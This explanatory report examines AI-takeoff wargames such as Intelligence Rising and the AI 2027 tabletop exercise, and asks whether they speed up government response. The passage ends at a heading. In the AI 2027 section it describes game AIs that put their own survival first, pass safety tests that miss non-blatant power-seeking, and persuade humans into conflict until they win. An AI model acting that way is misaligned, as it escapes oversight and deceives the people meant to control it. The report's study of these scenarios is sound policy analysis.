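# Tabletop exercises and wargames of rapid AI progress, and whether they speed up the response

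## What these exercises are and how response time is counted

Tabletop exercises and wargames of rapid AI progress are role-plays of a crisis that has not happened yet. Officials, company staff and researchers play presidents, ministers and heads of AI laboratories. A facilitator describes events, and the players say what they would do. Universities and think tanks have run these exercises since the late 2010s, and governments have since taken part. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, from the US research organisation RAND, reports on sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

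Some prominent people think rehearsals of this kind can make a government or an AI company act sooner, but proof is harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, urges governments to run war games, write emergency plans and speed up their institutions. Even in disaster medicine, where exercises are routine, the *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* concluded that, for lack of research, nobody knows whether the usual ways of assessing an exercise work. To tell whether exercises speed up the response, we would need to measure at least how much time the danger leaves for action and how long the response takes.

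### AI takeoff and the warning window

AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress becomes very fast, typically because AI does much of the research that improves AI. Chan and colleagues worry about a loop in which better systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds even better systems, so that advances that would have taken years arrive within months. The loop speeds up if the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. They cite estimates suggesting that it would, in which case progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Shortages of computing power for experiments, or training runs that last for months, could still slow the loop, and the evidence on those is mixed.

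Estimates of takeoff speed vary widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence and called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months to years, and fast if minutes to days. Exercise designers have to choose a length. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling paper on AI agreements, borrows an 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and repeats its main results with a 36-month takeoff. It treats the 18 months as a scenario input and does not claim that a real takeoff would last that long.

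The warning window is the time between the first usable sign of a danger and the last moment when action could still prevent or limit it. A sign is usable only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) similarly defines control over AI as requiring people with the information, authority, independence and time to step in while they can still change the outcome. In an AI takeoff, the early signs would probably appear inside companies, because they use their new systems internally before selling them. A company's window could therefore open weeks or months before a government's, although both would close at the same moment.

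The end of the window is also unclear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that once harmful effects have spread into other systems, switching off the source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier damage in place. A late response can therefore still help. Nobody can know the length of the window in advance, so every exercise has to assume one. Ordinary lawmaking would take longer than most plausible assumptions allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

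### Five kinds of exercise

The *HSEEP manual* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), divides exercises into those in which people talk and those in which they carry out procedures, which is the distinction that matters for questions about speed.

The simplest kind is the discussion exercise, in which a facilitator presents a situation and asks participants what they would decide and why. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) calls one common form a decision game and says it lasts one to two hours. The participants' answers usually don't affect what happens next in the scenario. Such a session can show which question stalls people. For example, officials might spend forty minutes on whether the interior ministry or the defence ministry is in charge. But the session doesn't measure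 how long a ministry takes to issue an order, because nobody in the room has to draft one, clear it with the lawyers and get it signed.

In a tabletop exercise, participants take assigned roles and say how they would respond to a scenario, without moving any real resources. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes basic exercises, in which the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems, from more advanced ones, in which scripted messages change the situation during play. *Exercise Types*, a guide from the US hospital group Yale New Haven Health, gives four to eight hours as the typical length. The roles add useful detail about delay by showing whom each player thinks they must consult, in what order, and who waits for whom, though any duration the exercise produces is still a player's guess.

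In a wargame, opposing players' decisions change what happens next. This requires adjudication, the process of deciding what the players' actions lead to, usually by a facilitator's ruling. Hesitating can put a team at a disadvantage because a rival can move while the team is still arguing, but the facilitator decides how large that disadvantage is. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) warns that wargames are neither reproducible nor predictive, and that a single run can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. Organisers use these terms loosely and often call AI games with rival teams tabletop exercises.

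A wargame can still measure delay if its designers use real figures and let planning run at its real pace. The handbook's example dates from 1905, when Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, transports were so scarce that only 22 were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days, too late to save France. British planners then reworked mobilisation and the Channel crossing. The ministry credits the game with helping to put the British force in the right place in 1914. That may be generous, since it also lists among the game's results the Entente Cordiale, an agreement Britain and France signed in 1904, before the game. The gap between seven days and 34 is still a real finding about speed, based on a count of the available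 ships.

In a functional exercise, staff work in their real operations centres and carry out their procedures in response to a simulated event. Controllers introduce developments from a prepared list and the clock runs in real time, but trucks and supplies normally stay where they are. Crimson Contagion, the US government's 2019 rehearsal of an influenza pandemic, was a functional exercise. Observers can time how long a request takes to get from one agency to another and see who sends it back. They can only guess how long delivery would take unless the organisers also run a full-scale exercise, which does move people and equipment.

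A drill tests a single operation, usually within one organisation, against an established standard. In a timed drill, that standard is a number of minutes or hours. This is the only kind of exercise on this list designed to produce a figure that organisers can compare from year to year. For example, an AI company could ring its duty officer at three in the morning and time how long it takes to reach someone with the power to halt a training run. The result would be precise, but it would not show whether anyone would have noticed the problem or agreed that it justified a halt.

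Exercises that allow better measurement take more planning and training time. FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* shows this time rising steadily from seminars to full-scale exercises, and most AI exercises so far are towards the end that takes less time.

### The stages of a response

Response time is the time from the first usable sign of a danger until a measure against it takes effect. Dividing it into stages is useful because delays at different stages have different remedies.

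The first step is detection, when somebody notices the sign and reports it. The second is attribution, or working out what caused it. In ordinary cyber defence, this means asking who did it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting AI systems that have slipped out of control, argues that for AI the question becomes "what?" An odd pattern of activity might come from a misaligned system, a human intruder who has taken one over, normal operation under unusual conditions, or a company showing off. Next, officials have to judge that they are facing a crisis and that routine channels will not do. They have to find a person with the legal authority to order the measure, as well as the money and people for it. Finally, somebody has to carry it out.

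If each stage starts only when the one before it has finished, the response time R is a plain sum of the times t for the stages:

R = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

In an invented example, detecting takes 3 days, attributing 7, judging that it is a crisis 5, finding the authority 10, and the last two stages, finding the resources and carrying out the measure, 15 together. The total is 40 days, so the response misses a 30-day warning window by ten days. If an exercise exposes the confusion over authority, the stage everybody complained about, and the government settles the matter in advance, that stage might shrink from 10 days to one. The total would then be 31 days, still one day longer than the window.

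Real organisations do several things at once, so the longest path through the stages determines the total time. If the invented 15 days are split into 6 for finding money and people and 9 for carrying out the measure, and the 6 run alongside the 10 days spent seeking authority, the total falls from 40 days to 34. If the government then cuts the authority stage from 10 days to 1, it saves only 4 days, because the measure must still wait 6 days for money and people. The total is then 30 days, which is the last day of the window. An exercise may therefore find a genuine delay that hardly matters because something slower was running alongside it.

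Outbreak control has real figures of this sort, which AI policy does not yet have. Health agencies increasingly use a target called 7-1-7: detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day, and complete seven early response actions within another seven days. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) dated these steps for 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. In 80 percent of cases, at least one response action began within a day of notification. Completing all seven took a median of eight days and at most 72. The study counts the response as complete when the last of the seven actions finishes, which is an application of the longest-path rule. The countries chose which events to include, so the percentages may not hold for outbreaks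 in general.

Small failures also add up across stages. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 events in Thailand. Officials detected 85 percent on time, notified 73 percent on time and responded to 83 percent on time, but only half of the events met all three targets. A government that rehearses one stage well has therefore shown rather little about how it would perform across all of them.

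### Scenario time and clock time

Exercises involve both clock time, which is the real time that passes in the room, and scenario time, which is the time that passes in the story. Most games link the two with turns, which are rounds of play that each represent a set span of scenario time. Some use a running game clock instead, which serves the same purpose.

Designers have to compress time. *Wargaming Strategic Linkage* (2019), a study of military games with several levels of command, notes that a game of a 90-day conflict takes at least 90 hours if each day needs at least an hour of play. Few ministers can spare that long, so each turn covers a longer period or the facilitator jumps ahead. *Utopia or Oblivion?*, by Gartenstein-Ross and Urban, describes a game played in 2021 that opened in 2026 and jumped to 2036 halfway through.

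Briefings and arguments run in real time whatever the game clock shows, so the delay they add in game time depends on how much the game compresses time. If an hour of play stands for a day, a two-hour argument takes two days of game time. If half an hour stands for three months, the same argument takes a year. Neither figure is evidence of how long a real cabinet would take. Long turns also hide differences in speed. When a turn covers three months, a ministry that signs an order in ten days looks the same as one that needs eighty. Facilitators can also create delays that no player chose. *Wargaming Strategic Linkage* reports a complaint from a US Air Force general whose team ended the day with an order to keep bombing certain enemy positions. Overnight, the controllers jumped several weeks ahead and moved the enemy elsewhere, but had the aircraft keep bombing the empty positions because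 those were the team's last orders.

The starting point matters just as much. If a facilitator begins by announcing that an AI system has escaped its developer's control, the players skip detection and attribution. In the invented example above, that removes ten of the 40 days, so a response that would have missed the window appears to arrive just in time. RAND's Day After exercises start late in this sense because they place officials in a crisis already under way, though they can still be informative about the later stages.

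### How an exercise could save time

The most direct way for an exercise to speed up a response is to help officials get to know each other. Officials who have spent a day together know whom to call and what the other agency can do, which ought to shorten attribution and the argument over whether there is a crisis. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, a study of the response to a terrorist attack, describes this individual learning as one of two benefits that exercises may have. The other is that organisations find gaps in their plans, training and resources. Familiarity between officials is lost as people change jobs.

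A playbook, a plan written in advance that assigns tasks for a given kind of crisis, lasts longer. It can include an escalation threshold, a condition agreed beforehand that moves an incident to a higher level of response, so that responders don't have to debate from scratch whether the incident is serious enough. Thai law works somewhat like this for 13 especially dangerous diseases, which officials must report within three hours and investigate within twelve. Watakulsin and colleagues found that 95 percent of events involving these diseases met the notification target and 99 percent met the response target, well above the average for all events. The rule may explain only part of this, since officials would presumably respond quickly to a disease like Ebola anyway. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, describes AI-specific incident playbooks as still at an early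 stage and lists unclear authority among the weaknesses that leave organisations exposed.

Granting authority beforehand removes a stage almost entirely. Armed forces do this with rules of engagement, which let lower commanders act within set limits and ask for permission only to go beyond them. A government could do the same for an order to pause work at a data centre. Automated limits go further and take effect on a warning signal before anyone understands the cause, so they sometimes respond to false alarms. The obstacle is political, because officials could also abuse a fast power quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly drafted mechanism could let a government slow every AI company except the one it favours.

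Buying capacity in advance shortens the last stages, which are often the longest. Bochner and colleagues recorded 56 causes of slow response, and the most common, with nine cases, was a lack of money or other resources to get started. They also cite a Nigerian study in which a standing fund for outbreak investigations made responses faster. In the invented example, cutting the final 15 days to five and deciding in advance who has authority would reduce the total to 21 days, with nine days to spare.

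The exercise itself provides only familiarity. Someone still has to write the plan, sign the delegation or pay for the capacity afterwards. An after-action report is supposed to start that work by recording what went wrong and listing corrective actions, each a specific change with an owner and a deadline. A government can check whether a change saves time if it records when each stage of its real responses, or of repeated timed drills, happens before and after the change.

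## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams run governments and technology companies during a race to build very powerful AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024, and reported that governments in the game usually acted too late. They posted the study as a preprint in 2024 and published it in the journal Futures in 2025, and they say it is the first to report results from using games to anticipate AI futures. They are unusually open about how they built the game, so a reader can work out how much of the delay came from the players and how much from the rules.

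### From free-form role-play to a structured game

The project began in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out a role-play about AI strategy with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's page on the game, *Intelligence Rising*, Avin's first session had three players and "did not end well".

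For two years the game had hardly any rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events with three to 70 participants each. Players chose their own roles and could attempt whatever they liked, and the facilitator decided the outcome, sometimes using a random number generator. The designers wanted players to be realistic without being too cautious, so they suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player considered only 10 percent likely. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with 17.1 percent unemployment, a mostly contented public living on a universal basic income, and China preparing to settle 10,000 people on Mars. Newspapers in the game were also reporting that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), with sources'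 estimates of the chance that it was safe ranging from 25 to 75 percent. The stories varied so much that Avin and colleagues found it difficult to identify patterns across them.

A five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019 produced the first structured version, with fixed teams, a limit on actions and a chart of technologies to research. A second workshop followed in February 2020. The game then moved online because of the pandemic, and the designers wrote formal conditions for winning and losing and simplified the technology chart. In 2022, players started meeting in person again and a new charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over running the game. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on recent research into how governments might regulate the most advanced AI. The 43-game study excludes all games that used the policy tree.

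### How a turn works

A game usually has four teams of two or three people, with two teams playing states and two playing companies. The original line-up was the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, a March 2025 news report, mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek as newer choices. Each turn represents two years, according to CSER, and takes about half an hour, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides explaining the rules to players.

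The teams first plan and negotiate. Each then commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen for that turn. A team has two policy actions, which can be almost anything. A government might pass a law, hack a rival or lure researchers from abroad. At least one action must be public. If the other is secret, the facilitator resolves it privately. Teams draw on four kinds of strength, measured in points: hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and a budget.

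Each team must also assign all of its AI researchers, which the game calls "talent", to projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on others. The online version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as deeply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Teams earn rewards for successes along the way. In the slides' examples, a paper on a general language model earns a point of talent, a text-completion product a point of budget, and automated propaganda a point of soft power.

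The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, rolling several six-sided dice and counting a five or a six as a success. In the 2019 version, a research project got one die for each point of talent assigned to it. If one success is enough, the chance of succeeding with n dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 33 percent with one die, 56 percent with two and 70 percent with three. Finally, the facilitator tells the players how the world has changed. These changes may include "concerns", harmful side effects of AI applications that the designers wrote in advance. Players can use their actions to reduce these concerns.

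A team wins if it stays three points ahead of everybody else in one of the four strengths for a full turn, or if it develops transformative AI safely. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if somebody builds transformative AI without enough safety work. The facilitator makes a final dice roll to decide whether the AI is safe, and the safety research that teams have completed improves the odds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed somewhat in how they handled this step.

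### What the facilitators reported about speed

In most of the games, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for. A company would release a new product that caused a problem, and while the government dealt with the problem, the company moved on to the next generation. This cycle repeated several times in a single game, and governments still didn't get ahead of it. Their policies were generally reactive and quickly went out of date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even governments that tried to act in advance often did too little, and that attention tended to fade after some early action. By the end of the game, teams were negotiating under time pressure, and those negotiations usually failed.

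Companies contributed to the delay. Axios quotes the developers' finding that firms emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes turned to military force to stop the leader.

In one online game, the US team spent three turns, representing six years, on an international agreement to halt most work on more capable AI and concentrate on safety. All four teams eventually joined. Then China came close to winning through cyber power, and the US team quietly let Alphabet break the agreement so it could develop cyber weapons. Alphabet pursued human-level AI instead. By the time one of the two US players realized this, the team had used both of its actions for the turn. The player had about two minutes to respond and did nothing, thinking only afterwards of sending in the army. China attacked Alphabet's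 headquarters.

The game's limit on orders may explain why the government seems to react too slowly, since a real president who has already given two orders can give a third.

### How much of the slowness comes from the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments take the initiative. When companies do race ahead of passive governments, that result reflects the design and isn't evidence about the real world. Players still choose whether to take the initiative, and their choice could surprise the designers, but several other rules make taking it hard.

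The limit on actions is the most obvious. A government gets two actions in each two-year turn, or ten in a ten-year game, and these have to cover AI regulation, diplomacy, defence, espionage and anything else the team cares about. The designers introduced the limit to make attention scarce. Leaders' attention is scarce in reality too, but real governments have ministries that work at the same time, so acting in one area doesn't stop work in another. In the game, a team that regulates AI in the first turn has to give up something else to regulate it again in the second. This trade-off may explain some of the fading attention that the facilitators noticed.

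Teams don't have to give up anything similar to do AI research. They must assign all their researchers every turn, whatever else they do, though they can choose to put them on safety work. Some successes earn more talent and therefore more dice. The game's design assumes that progress happens by default and regulation takes a decision, which may well be true of the real world.

Simultaneous moves add a delay that no player can avoid. Suppose a company develops automated propaganda and the facilitator announces the damage at the end of the turn. The government can spend an action on the problem in the following turn, and it learns whether the action worked when that turn ends, two years later. Even if the team never hesitates and tries once every turn, the average wait is 2/p years, where p is the probability that each attempt succeeds. With the dice odds above, that is just under three years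 with three dice, 3.6 years with two and six years with one. If a turn stood for one year instead, the government would respond twice as fast without anyone behaving differently. Two years is a reasonable time for passing a law but much too long for issuing an emergency order.

In other ways the rules make things easier for governments. When a concern arises, the facilitator explains what caused it, so the team can largely skip detection and attribution. A successful policy also takes effect immediately, without anyone having to hire inspectors or defend the measure in court. Response times in the game could therefore be longer or shorter than real ones, and the 43 games don't show which.

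The failed negotiations at the end are weaker evidence still. If half an hour of play stands for two years, each minute stands for about 24 days. The US player's two minutes of hesitation amounted to seven weeks, and the ten minutes or so in which the agreement fell apart amounted to eight months, which is long enough for diplomats to do a lot. A workshop also has to finish on time, so the last round of talks has a deadline unrelated to AI. Under the winning conditions, one team can win or everybody can lose, but the teams can't all win, so a team that expects to win soon has little reason to sign anything. In the online game, the facilitator also had the companies that nobody was playing continue their research after all four teams had agreed to stop, which put pressure on the agreement from the start.

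Still, the rules don't fully explain why players raced. The 2020 paper reports that in almost all games players kept pursuing more advanced technologies with all the resources they could spare, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. The designers formalised the winning conditions only after the version that paper describes, so those conditions can't be the whole reason. A government team with two free actions could also regulate first and build up its cyber power later, but many spent their actions elsewhere until something had gone wrong.

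At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or AI governance or were training to, and many of them came from groups with a particular interest in the risks of AI. If even these players put off regulation, the temptation to do so is probably strong. But the delay could also reflect what the players already believed. The facilitators ask them to behave as the real organisation would, so a player who believes that governments are slow will play a slow government.

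The study can't separate these explanations because the core rules didn't change significantly over the 43 games, but a fairly simple experiment could. Organisers could randomly assign groups to have either two or four actions per turn, then record the turn in which each government first regulates AI. If the governments with four actions regulated much earlier, the limit on actions would explain much of the delay. If they spent the extra actions on espionage, the players' priorities would be the better explanation.

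The designers have noticed such effects. In the first structured games, the number of possible research projects grew so quickly that some players chose at random or took the first one that seemed good enough. Avin and colleagues thought this was partly an artefact of the rules, though it might also reflect a real problem if AI speeds up AI research. The later version has a simpler technology tree.

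The designers also acknowledge that they made AI progress fast on purpose, because a fast game is more dramatic and nobody can convincingly role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100. They also argued that if transformative AI is only decades away, decision-makers need to prepare for it. Facilitators mention this bias toward fast progress in every debrief. But with a slower technology tree, governments would have more turns between breakthroughs and might look fairly competent.

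Gruetzemacher and colleagues also cite evidence from outside the game, noting that deaths from car accidents took roughly a century of regulation to bottom out and that social media went unregulated for more than ten years. These examples make a slow government response plausible, but they would be equally good evidence without the game.

### Who played, and what the facilitators remembered

The players were not a sample of governments. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with AI risk, and had between 20 and 60 participants each. In the other 38, an existing group arranged to play, usually with eight to 12 people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues classify these groups as follows:

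| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tank or NGO | 7 |
| University course | 7 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 |
| Student group | 6 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

The study has no category for games with government bodies, although the three under "other" might include one. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom. The four sessions with AI companies may offer some evidence of how people in that industry behave, but the study doesn't report them separately. Its account of slow governments therefore comes largely from games in which students, researchers and think-tank staff played the governments.

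The games had three facilitators, who ran some of them jointly. Avin ran 20, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15. After each game they were supposed to fill in a form, describing the early, middle, late and final stages and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage or agreements between states, by how strongly they had featured. They did this for 17 games, or 40 percent. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client with similar content.

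Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, had not facilitated any of the games and led the effort to collect what the others remembered. He gave each of them a document based on their own forms to refresh their memory. They then separately listed answers to three questions, about what policymakers should know, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how their own views had changed. In a final session they sorted the answers into clusters and discussed them.

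This is a sensible way to collect expert opinion, and because the facilitators wrote their lists separately, each could disagree before hearing the others. But it can't supply reliable frequencies. For the 26 games without a form, the facilitators relied mainly on memory, in some cases of sessions up to four years earlier, so "most games" in the study is an impression, not a count. People also tend to remember disasters better than uneventful turns in which a regulation worked. Even the completed forms may not help much with questions of speed, because the study doesn't mention any entry for when a government first acted, though some of the narratives may include it.

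The authors list several biases in their own study. There were few facilitators, and existing ones recruited new ones through their professional networks. The same people designed the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they acknowledge steering the stories, both openly and unintentionally. The facilitators also exchanged experiences regularly throughout the period, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers.

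The online game shows how small such a push can be. The player for China had been considering anonymous cyberattacks against Alphabet. The facilitator mentioned that other countries would condone the use of military force, and China then used it. A count of military escalations across the games would include this one, even though the idea came from the facilitator.

The games show that informed people, given a plausible starting point, find it easy to act out a race between companies followed by late and hurried regulation. As with any wargame, this makes the outcome plausible but doesn't show that it is probable. The design therefore can't support Axios's claim that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition in AI.

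### The case for the game as training

Most of these objections matter less if the game is mainly for teaching, as the authors say it is. CSER wants it to make transformative AI feel plausible to policy teams and students and to pass on lessons from AI governance research. It can do both with an exaggerated timeline, just as a flight simulator can teach trainees by giving them far more engine failures than they will ever have in the air.

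Avin and colleagues also cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting what the parties to a conflict will decide. Experts and novices both forecast poorly when asked to imagine themselves in someone else's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with each other came much closer to the real decisions. This is a good reason to take role-play seriously as a guide to which option people choose. The research doesn't show whether role-play also predicts how long they take to choose, particularly when the rules fix the length of a turn.

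Players' accounts suggest that the lesson can be strong. The US player who froze for two minutes came away with a much more vivid sense of how a catastrophic mistake might happen. The player for China had played before and said that experience made their early moves more decisive. This is the only hint in the material that practice makes people faster. It is a small one, because that player had learned how this game works, including how to use secret actions, and most of that knowledge would be no use to a minister.

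An official would also need to find four to five hours for a normal session, or about three for the shortest workable version. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had put a lot of effort into a shorter version and "it just doesn't work". Playing online would save travel, but online players tend to lose interest or start answering emails. In March 2025 Gruetzemacher still hoped to bring the game to an audience in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration.

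According to CSER's page, the team surveys players before and after the game and will release publications "shortly". The 2025 study also mentions forthcoming work on evaluation. Those results are hard to find, though they may exist. Surveys would mainly show whether players know more or think differently after the game. Testing whether they respond faster would require timing their decisions, in a later exercise or in their actual jobs, and comparing those times with those of colleagues who had not played.

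The charity behind Intelligence Rising has moved on to other games. *Decision-Making at the Edge*, an undated SXSW London event listing, advertises a session with speakers from Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency on Science 2030, a role-play about AI in scientific research. The listing presents gaming as an answer to forecasting methods that have become too slow, but gives no results.

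Results from the policy-tree version are equally hard to find, though they could show more about response time than the original 43 games. In the older version, a government team had half an hour to both invent policies and choose between them. The policy tree offers options that researchers have already worked out, like a playbook. If governments with the tree acted earlier while still having only two actions per turn, the lack of ready-made plans was probably part of what delayed them in the older version. If they acted just as late, the more likely cause would be the limit on actions or the players' own priorities, and writing more plans probably wouldn't help much.

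## The AI Futures Project's takeoff exercise

A turn in Intelligence Rising lasts two years, which is longer than some forecasters expect an entire AI takeoff to last. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 18-month takeoff mentioned earlier, runs an exercise with turns of one to three months. The exercise begins when AI is about to take over much of AI research, so the whole session takes place during the takeoff.

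The AI Futures Project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. The group's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. In one of its two endings, the company and the government race ahead and humanity dies out. In the other, they slow down. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run the exercise more than 30 times. A session takes four hours and suits eight to 14 people, although one player, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, remembered it taking more than six hours.

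### Roles, turns and rulings

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a game played by about a dozen people around a conference table. Adler played the AI, and one man played the entire AI safety community. Other participants played the US president and the president's chief of staff.

The AI player rolls dice at the start to determine the AI's values. Adler's roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Other rolls can produce an AI that shares human values or one with a mixture of goals. The danger therefore varies from game to game, and a government that does nothing will sometimes suffer no harm as a result.

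Adler points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than any human player. It would also think faster, but the person playing the AI has the same half-hour per turn as the person playing the president, so the AI's speed advantage has to come from the facilitator's rulings.

In the original version, play starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that is better at coding than any human and China has stolen a copy. The organisers chose this date because they consider it the last point in their story that is anywhere near a robust prediction. They also think major government intervention is unlikely before then. Any government slowness before April 2027 is therefore an assumption of the exercise, and the players' decisions affect only what happens afterwards.

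*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an undated event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes what seems to be a later version. This version starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has an AI that works like a remote employee. The roles are the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Players are supposed to act on what their character would know and want. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everybody else, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain.

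Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, so a 20-minute argument about who can order a halt uses up between three weeks and two months of the government's time in the game. Other organisers choose their own pace. Parzival's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* advertised an adaptation with ten minutes of play for each month, which matches the original's fastest pace.

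### How the exercise sets the speed of AI research

AI improves at the pace described in *AI 2027* unless the players change that, for example by agreeing to a pause.

The scenario expresses the pace as an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time needed to run experiments, but it covers only progress from better algorithms. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power.

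In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By autumn 2027, according to a summary by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, OpenBrain's AI makes a year's worth of progress in a week. At that speed, a one-month turn covers more than four years of ordinary research.

The multiplier describes relative speed, so it doesn't mean that AI improves without limit. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a field where human researchers would reach diminishing returns after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI researchers would reach the same point in 18 to 37 days. All of that progress could happen before a government's next monthly briefing.

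In the organisers' story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks over the course of 2027. The organisers think this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. With two-month turns, that range runs from about one turn to 30. Even a very skilled government player could not make up for a difference that large.

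### Why a faster takeoff leaves fewer decisions

Suppose a dangerous AI arrives after 70 months' worth of research at the ordinary human pace, and each turn covers two months. In one game the multiplier stays at five, so every turn adds 10 months' worth of research. In the other it starts at five and doubles each turn, so the first three turns add 10, 20 and 40 months' worth. In both games the government refuses to act until research is halfway to the dangerous AI.

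| | Multiplier stays at 5 | Multiplier doubles each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Turns until the dangerous AI arrives | 7 | 3 |
| Scenario time until it arrives | 14 months | 6 months |
| Whole turns left after the halfway point | 3 | 0 |
| Scenario time left after the halfway point | 7 months | Under 8 weeks |

The second government is no slower than the first. At the end of its second turn, AI has covered 30 of the 70 months and still looks less than halfway to the dangerous AI, but that AI exists by the government's next turn.

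One-month turns would give the players another decision, but the drop from seven months to eight weeks would remain. A government facing a takeoff like this would have to act on much weaker evidence than it is used to, or arrange for a measure to start automatically when AI progress reaches an agreed level.

### Two games with an alarmed government

A participant in two variants of the exercise wrote about both without identifying the other players. In each, the organisers made one government much more worried about AI and more competent than they expect it to be in reality.

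In the first, that government was the United States. The president's team knew about the danger from the beginning and led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. China was happy to sign because the United States would probably win the race without a deal, and almost any agreement that gave China a share of the future was better than losing. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back it because they feared opposing Washington.

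In the second variant the alarmed government was China, and the AIs won easily. The game started about nine months before superintelligence. China regarded both an AI takeover and American dominance as unacceptable and tried to negotiate a pause, but the United States had far more computing power and the leading American company didn't care much about the risk. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they checked for blatantly bad behaviour, and this AI sought power within certain ethical limits. It also used persuasion to play the humans against each other, though the participant doubts that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in these games.

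China's detection time in that game was zero, and it knew what it wanted from the start. It had around nine months' warning, or between three and nine turns, but no way to make American companies stop. Speeding up the other stages of a response makes no difference if one stage never finishes.

Kokotajlo thought China could have been bolder and pushed for a deal sooner, and he wanted to replay the variant to see whether that would work. A replay would be worthwhile because, with only one game of each kind, the different results might come from the balance of power, the particular players or a few dice rolls. The two games also can't show how quickly an ordinary government would recognise the danger, because the organisers made alarm part of the role.

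An adaptation of the exercise for animal-welfare campaigners offers some evidence on how fast players can act when they want to. The organisation Sentient Futures ran it in Warsaw in September 2025 with 19 leaders of the animal movement, over four rounds and three hours. In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat by executive order. Later it tightened chip export controls, and some advocacy groups lost their charitable status. The parties also agreed to pause AI progress, but the pause soon collapsed.

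The campaigners were the ones who moved slowly, because opportunities opened and closed too quickly for public pressure, their usual method, to work. They also suspected that none of the animal groups had prepared a strategy beforehand. So the format does allow a government to move fast, at least when one person can give the order and the player already knows what to order. A verified agreement between rivals requires much more. Sentient Futures cautions that the game simplified a great deal and was limited by how well the players understood their characters.

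### How the exercise and the scenario fed each other

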